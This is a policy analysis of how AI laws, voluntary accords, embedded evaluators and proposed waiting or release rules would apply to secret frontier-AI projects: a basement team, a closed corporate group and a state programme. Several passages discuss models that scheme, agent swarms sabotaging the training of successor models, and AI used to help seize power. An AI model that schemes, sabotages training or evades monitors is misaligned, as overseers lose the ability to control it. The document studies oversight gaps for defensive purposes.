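Neither law does much about a secret government programme. Both exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. New York's law imposes duties only on people and organisations outside government, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company could therefore have fewer duties under California's law once it started working for a secret federal project.

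### The European Union's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The basement team would still need ten years to reach that. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market.

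These duties clearly apply to a model on the European market, but it is less clear whether they apply to one that a company only uses itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report on internal deployment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, points out that the Act also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use". The Act exempts research and testing only before a system is put into service. On this reading, the exemption ends when a company starts using a model to help build its successor.

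Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Stix and colleagues dismiss this exemption because they find it in a recital, an introductory passage with no binding force under European law, but articles are binding. The passage on own use also refers to AI systems, while for general-purpose models the Act mentions only placing them on the market. Their reading is weaker than they suggest, although a court might still decide that a company's race to build a better product is not scientific research. Otherwise, the Act would exempt the use of unreleased models that causes the most concern. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, which would include most secret state programmes.

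### Apollo's review of other laws and industries

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, most of them bills that had not passed, to see whether "deploying" an AI system could include using it inside the company that built it. They thought it could in most cases. Three federal bills and one from Vermont defined a deployer as someone who operates AI for internal use or for themselves. Colorado's AI Act and many state bills defined deploying as "use". Texas defined it as "put into effect or commercialize", which suggests that a company can deploy a system without selling it.

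The review shows that legislators know how to write a law that covers internal use, but not that existing laws control the dangerous kinds. Many of the state texts deal with AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Stix and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses an internal system to assign tasks to its engineers. A proposed law in Washington State could have applied if the system discriminated against some of them, but would not have covered a system that was quietly designing its own successor. California later took the opposite approach to the word "deploy" in SB 53, which reserves it for giving a model to outsiders and covers internal use in separate clauses.

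Other hazardous industries offer a more useful comparison. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must first register with the health department and submit plans for security, biosafety and accidents. The attorney general also assesses the applicant. A chemical company that is still researching a new substance must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with it. Before test-marketing the substance, the company must convince the Environmental Protection Agency that the test is safe, and state the maximum amount it will make and number of people it will expose. Pesticide makers need a permit for field tests. Builders of experimental aircraft need a certificate that keeps their test flights away from crowded areas, and a research reactor needs both a construction permit and an operating licence.

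In all these industries, officials have some control before anyone sells a product. The rule for germs is especially relevant to small, secret AI projects because it applies to possession. Even a tiny laboratory with no revenue has to register if it keeps the Ebola virus. An equivalent AI law would apply to anyone who had a sufficiently dangerous model, no matter how few people or how little computing power it took to build.

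Such a law would be much harder to write for AI. The health department has a list of germs, and a laboratory can usually tell whether it has one. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous models, and developers may not know what a model can do until they have used it for weeks, as happened with Claude Mythos. A regulator can also ask a pesticide company for toxicity tests that most chemists accept, but auditors still miss many hidden aims in AI models.

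### Apollo's five recommendations

Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies and expect them to work best together, since each measure may catch problems that another misses.

Stix and colleagues would start by extending companies' published safety policies to internal use. Before anyone used a new model inside the company, experts would test whether it schemes (secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend) and whether the company could control it if it did. Depending on the results, the company would apply restrictions it had promised in advance. Stix and colleagues also want researchers to develop "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model would help someone seize power. By the time a model could replace a top AI researcher, they think its weights should be protected at RAND's security level 4 or higher, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached.

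Next, each company would write a policy on who may use its strongest models and for what. Security researchers might get full access and the sales team none. The policy would apply to AI agents as well as people, and access would narrow as models became more capable.

To enforce this, an internal team would run the tests and report to a separate oversight board, which would decide whether staff could use the model. The board could review usage every day, demand more tests and call in outside experts. Its members might be independent specialists or, for the most capable models, government officials. The board would be the strongest obstacle to a closed group, provided the group did not control it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and mention that OpenAI's previous board could not enforce its decisions.

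Before internal use began, the company would also share a description of each model's abilities and safeguards with the staff who would use it and with selected government agencies. The public would get only an outline of how the company supervises its models, because more detail might intensify the race. Stix and colleagues accept that voters will not know what the strongest model can do, as long as some officials do. Daniel Kokotajlo would tell the public far more.

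Finally, companies and governments would prepare emergency plans together, with a system for recognising incidents and a whistleblower channel run by an independent third party. In return for cooperation, a government could offer companies electricity, security clearances or help against spies. These rewards would appeal to a company with huge data centres, but less to a small secret team, which needs very little electricity and would lose its main protection, secrecy, by applying for a clearance.

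### The White House accord

Some of these ideas appeared in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company that trains frontier models should have controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

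The accord covers training, so it applies whether or not a model is released, but it creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the accord, the government may eventually turn these measures into law. Until then, a signatory that ignored them would mainly risk embarrassment if somebody found out, and a small company that had not signed would not face even that risk.

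### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks after the accord, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access close to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

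OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | An outside auditor and an independent board committee | Six METR employees | Staff of all four, each within an agreed scope |
| Who may publish | The companies decide | METR, without Anthropic's approval | The assessors |
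| Who may redact | The companies decide | Anthropic, though METR may disclose that it did | OpenAI, which may also ask for a delay |
| Who may stop a model | The company | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report. It did neither, but under the new terms it redacted much of the key evidence in METR's October assessment. Greater access seems to have led to more redactions, because the evaluators saw more secrets that they could not publish. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely,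 and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Without METR's review, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring account of how close its models were to that threshold. The public cannot see most of the evidence, though, so it still has to trust METR's judgement.

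It is less clear whether evaluators would notice a closed group. Access close to an employee's helps them very little if most employees don't know about the strongest model either. Suppose 20 of a company's 5,000 employees know about a hidden system. If evaluators interviewed 100 employees at random, they would have about a 33 percent chance of interviewing at least one of the 20, who would still have to reveal the system. They could improve their chances by checking how the company uses its chips, because a hidden system needs some of them.

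Even if the evaluators found the system, they could only report it. The company would decide whether to shut it down, unless the government stepped in, as the Commerce Department did in June.

### Bills in Congress and Amodei's principles

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law as of early December 2026.

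Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This would be a strong check on sales, but a company that never released its best model would not need approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is better suited to closed groups because it would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers sooner.

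On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined his own proposal for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public. California requires only confidential reports. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The government could block internal training and use, as well as sales, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

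Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points but thinks liability cannot ensure safety without regulation. Liability would be especially weak against a group that planned to seize power, since nobody could sue the group successfully once it controlled the courts.

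### A wait before a model builds its successor

The speed limit is Amodei's most specific proposal. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and work on alignment.

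Making a company wait before it uses a new model slows its research. Suppose its old model doubles the pace of research and its new model quadruples it. Without a wait, the company makes 4 × 4 = 16 months of ordinary progress in the four months after training the new model. With a 90-day wait, it uses the old model for three months and the new one for only one, and makes 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10 months of progress. With a 14-day wait, it makes about 15. The wait slows research most when each model is much better than the last, which is also when outsiders most need time to catch up.

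The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay AI progress. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A permanent 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though the project thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

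Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an American rule alone would not be enough. He also disagrees with Amodei about what else to restrict. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities before safety and security have improved to match, while the AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap has the advantage that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

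The assumption that the wait covers every small improvement is generous, because Amodei's proposal applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Somebody has to decide what counts as significant, and a company could improve its model a little every week and argue that no single version triggered the wait.

The 90-day wait also only bars a closed group from using its model to build a better one. During that time, the group could still use the model to plan a coup, look for flaws in military software or design weapons, and the rest of the world might know nothing about the model.

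### Releasing the model during the wait

Patel presents his 90-day release rule as an amendment to Amodei's proposal. His rule would require that the public be able to use the model throughout the wait. He thinks this would help developers find and fix alignment problems, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and prevent one company from gaining too much power. It would also limit the gap between internal and public models.

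The proposals would have set different dates for using Claude Mythos in capabilities research. If training ended when internal use began on 24 February 2026, Anthropic could have started this research on 10 March under its own 14-day rule, or on 25 May under a 90-day wait. Patel's rule starts the 90 days when the public can use a model of this class, which was 9 June, so it would have delayed the research until 7 September. Anthropic would probably have tried to release the model sooner if Patel's rule had applied.

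Critics object that some models may be too dangerous to release, because determined users might get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon without being detected. Patel replies that such a model is also too dangerous to use internally to build its successor. If the company's monitors cannot catch a customer making a weapon, they probably cannot catch a swarm of agents sabotaging the next model's training either.

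Patel's reply works well for a model that might act against its developers, but less well for one that does what people tell it. An obedient model could be fairly safe with a few hundred careful researchers and very dangerous with millions of strangers, a few of whom want to kill people. Patel would let companies release the model with safeguards, including a public version that refuses to do advanced AI research. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters of this kind. But the public will not learn what the internal version can do if the filters block too much, and the critics' fears may come true if they block too little. Release also makes it easier for rivals to train their own models on the released model's answers.

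The rule would give companies a new reason to declare a model safe, because every day of further testing before release would also delay the next model. An outside evaluator would have to confirm that the safeguards were good enough and that the public version was close to the internal one. Patel intends the rule for the whole industry, since a company that followed it alone could lose its lead to one that did not.

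### Which forms of the scenario each measure reaches

A measure can be useful against one form of the scenario and useless against another. The table assumes that Congress and the companies adopt the proposals roughly as their supporters describe them. The authorities would have to find the team behind a basement project before they could apply any of these rules to it.

| Measure | Basement project | Closed group | Secret state programme |
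|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Too little computing power to count | Large developers report internal risks to a few state officials | Mostly exempt; gives way to conflicting federal contracts |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Too little computing power to count | Similar, if the model has a link to New York | Covers no government bodies |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably below the threshold | Uncertain if the model only does internal research | Exempt if purely for national security |
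| Whistleblower protection in SB 53 | None below 10²⁶ FLOP | Mainly protects safety staff | Little, especially under federal contracts |
| Apollo's five recommendations | Depend on a team that wants to cooperate | Strong if the group does not control the board | Not designed for it |
| White House accord | Team has not signed | Voluntary checks at six companies | Not covered |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody invites them | Useful if they can see the group's system | Only if the government lets them in |
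| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Little effect | Power to block models; SAFE AI adds evaluators inside companies | Weak, because the regulator belongs to the same government |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Easy to ignore | Slows self-improvement but does not reveal the model | Only if the state follows its own rule |
| Patel's release rule | Easy to ignore | Reveals much of what the model can do before it builds a successor | Incompatible with secrecy, so a state would probably exempt itself |
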